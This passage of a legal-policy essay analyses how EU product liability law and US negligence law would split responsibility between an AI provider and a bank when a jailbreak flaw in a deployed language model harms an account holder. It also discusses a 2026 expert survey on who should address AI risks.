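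The provider's remaining defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the provider itself knew, and the relevant period includes the time the provider had control. A provider that can still send updates probably still has control. The defense might succeed for harm that occurred before anybody could have found the wording, but the provider can't use it for harm that occurred after its own testers found it.

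The bank's responsibility depends mainly on what it knew. If the provider warned it and it kept using the tool without a filter, the account holder could accuse it of negligence under national law. If the bank had downloaded an open model and heard nothing, the account holder might have nobody else to sue, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model would probably be exempt, but one that a company gives away to attract paying customers might not be, since the Directive counts free supply as commercial if it is part of a business.

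In the United States, the provider's silence would be its biggest problem, because it knew the danger and had the bank's address.

### If the bank refused the fix

In the second scenario, the provider sent version 8 and the bank declined to install it. The bank now bears much more of the responsibility, because it knew of the danger, had the fix and kept using the faulty model. An American court would probably weigh these facts heavily in a negligence case.

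European law may not fully release the provider. The exception for updates that the owner doesn't install limits liability only for defects that appear after delivery, and the flaw in the bank's model was there from the beginning. A provider would answer that the model was safe by the standards of the time and became unsafe only when attackers developed a new technique, which is the kind of evolving risk the preamble addresses. Either view is plausible for jailbreaks, so a court would have to decide.

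If the court regards the defect as original, the bank's refusal doesn't reduce what the provider owes the account holder. The Directive lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person negligently failed to install an update, but the account holder had no access to the bank's servers. The bank's failures don't count against the account holder because the bank is a third party. The provider would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the bank. A warning may not protect the provider either, since under the Directive warnings can't make a defective product safe. However, the release of version 8 doesn't by itself prove that version 7 was defective.

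A delay is harder to judge than a refusal. The preamble's exception has no time limit, so it is unclear whether a bank 20 days into a 30-day test has failed to install the update. The bank would do best to keep records of when the fix arrived, which tests it ran, whether version 8 garbled any letters and what filter it used in the meantime. A bank that only waited for its next change window would find its delay harder to defend, and it couldn't easily blame its regulator, because US banking guidance doesn't set a testing period for generative AI.

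The exception would also do little to protect a company that installs the updates itself. In an AI Factory, AWS runs the machines, so a missing fix would usually be the vendors' responsibility unless the bank had insisted on an old version. A provider that leases keys can stop a faulty model even if the bank refuses to replace it, and a claimant could ask why it didn't. Keeping more control over a model therefore exposes a provider to more legal risk, which gives it a reason to hand over the files and let customers update the model themselves.

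### If the bank had fine-tuned the model

The third version of the case is the least predictable. Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
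- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Training a model to write in the bank's house style barely changes its purpose, and any provider that allows fine-tuning should have foreseen it. If the training also removed most of the model's refusals, the second condition is easy to meet, but the first is arguable. The bank could therefore be a manufacturer under the Directive even though its fine-tuning is hundreds of thousands of times below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a provider.

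A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A licence that expressly allows fine-tuning might count as consent, in which case the provider could remain liable for what the bank did. But a court may well require consent to the particular change, because it would be surprising if a general permission like Apache 2.0 made a developer liable for every derivative. Terms that forbid modification, like OpenAI's, avoid the problem.

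If the bank counts as a manufacturer, it can escape liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. That is easy to show for a car with new seats and faulty brakes, but harder for a language model, which has no separate part for refusals. A bank that trained an adapter and kept the original weights can gather evidence by removing the adapter and trying the hidden wording on the provider's model. If the original model fails in the same way, the defect almost certainly came from the provider, but if it refuses, the bank's training is the likely cause.

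Suppose the provider also offered version 8, but it wouldn't work with the bank's model unless the bank redid its fine-tuning. If the provider had promised to support fine-tuned models, it would be in a weak position. If it had promised to support only the original weights, and had supplied the corrected checkpoint and test prompts, it would have a good argument that the remaining work was the bank's responsibility. An account holder could sue both companies in either case, because two businesses liable for the same damage can each be required to pay all of it and settle their shares afterwards.

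### Where experts place the responsibility

The law leaves much of this open, so opinions about who should be responsible may influence how legislators and courts fill the gaps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

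For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Deployers, which include the bank, were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

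Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer's choices affect many risks at once, while deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. Their argument is convincing for a fault in the weights that affects thousands of customers, and it is consistent with holding the company that designed the product strictly liable.

The study didn't cover updates or distinguish between hosted and local models, so it doesn't establish who is responsible in the bank's case. It defined responsibility as a combination of three things: an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm. For a hosted model, the developer has all three. When the bank runs the model, the provider is the one that can write the correction, but the bank decides whether to keep running the faulty version. Experts could reasonably give different ratings depending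 on whether they had ChatGPT or a downloaded checkpoint in mind.

The panel also included only nine experts who worked at frontier AI companies, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than most. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the research and reviewed its design but did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. This could easily happen with a local model if the provider considers its job done once it has uploaded version 8, while the bank assumes the provider would have phoned about anything urgent.
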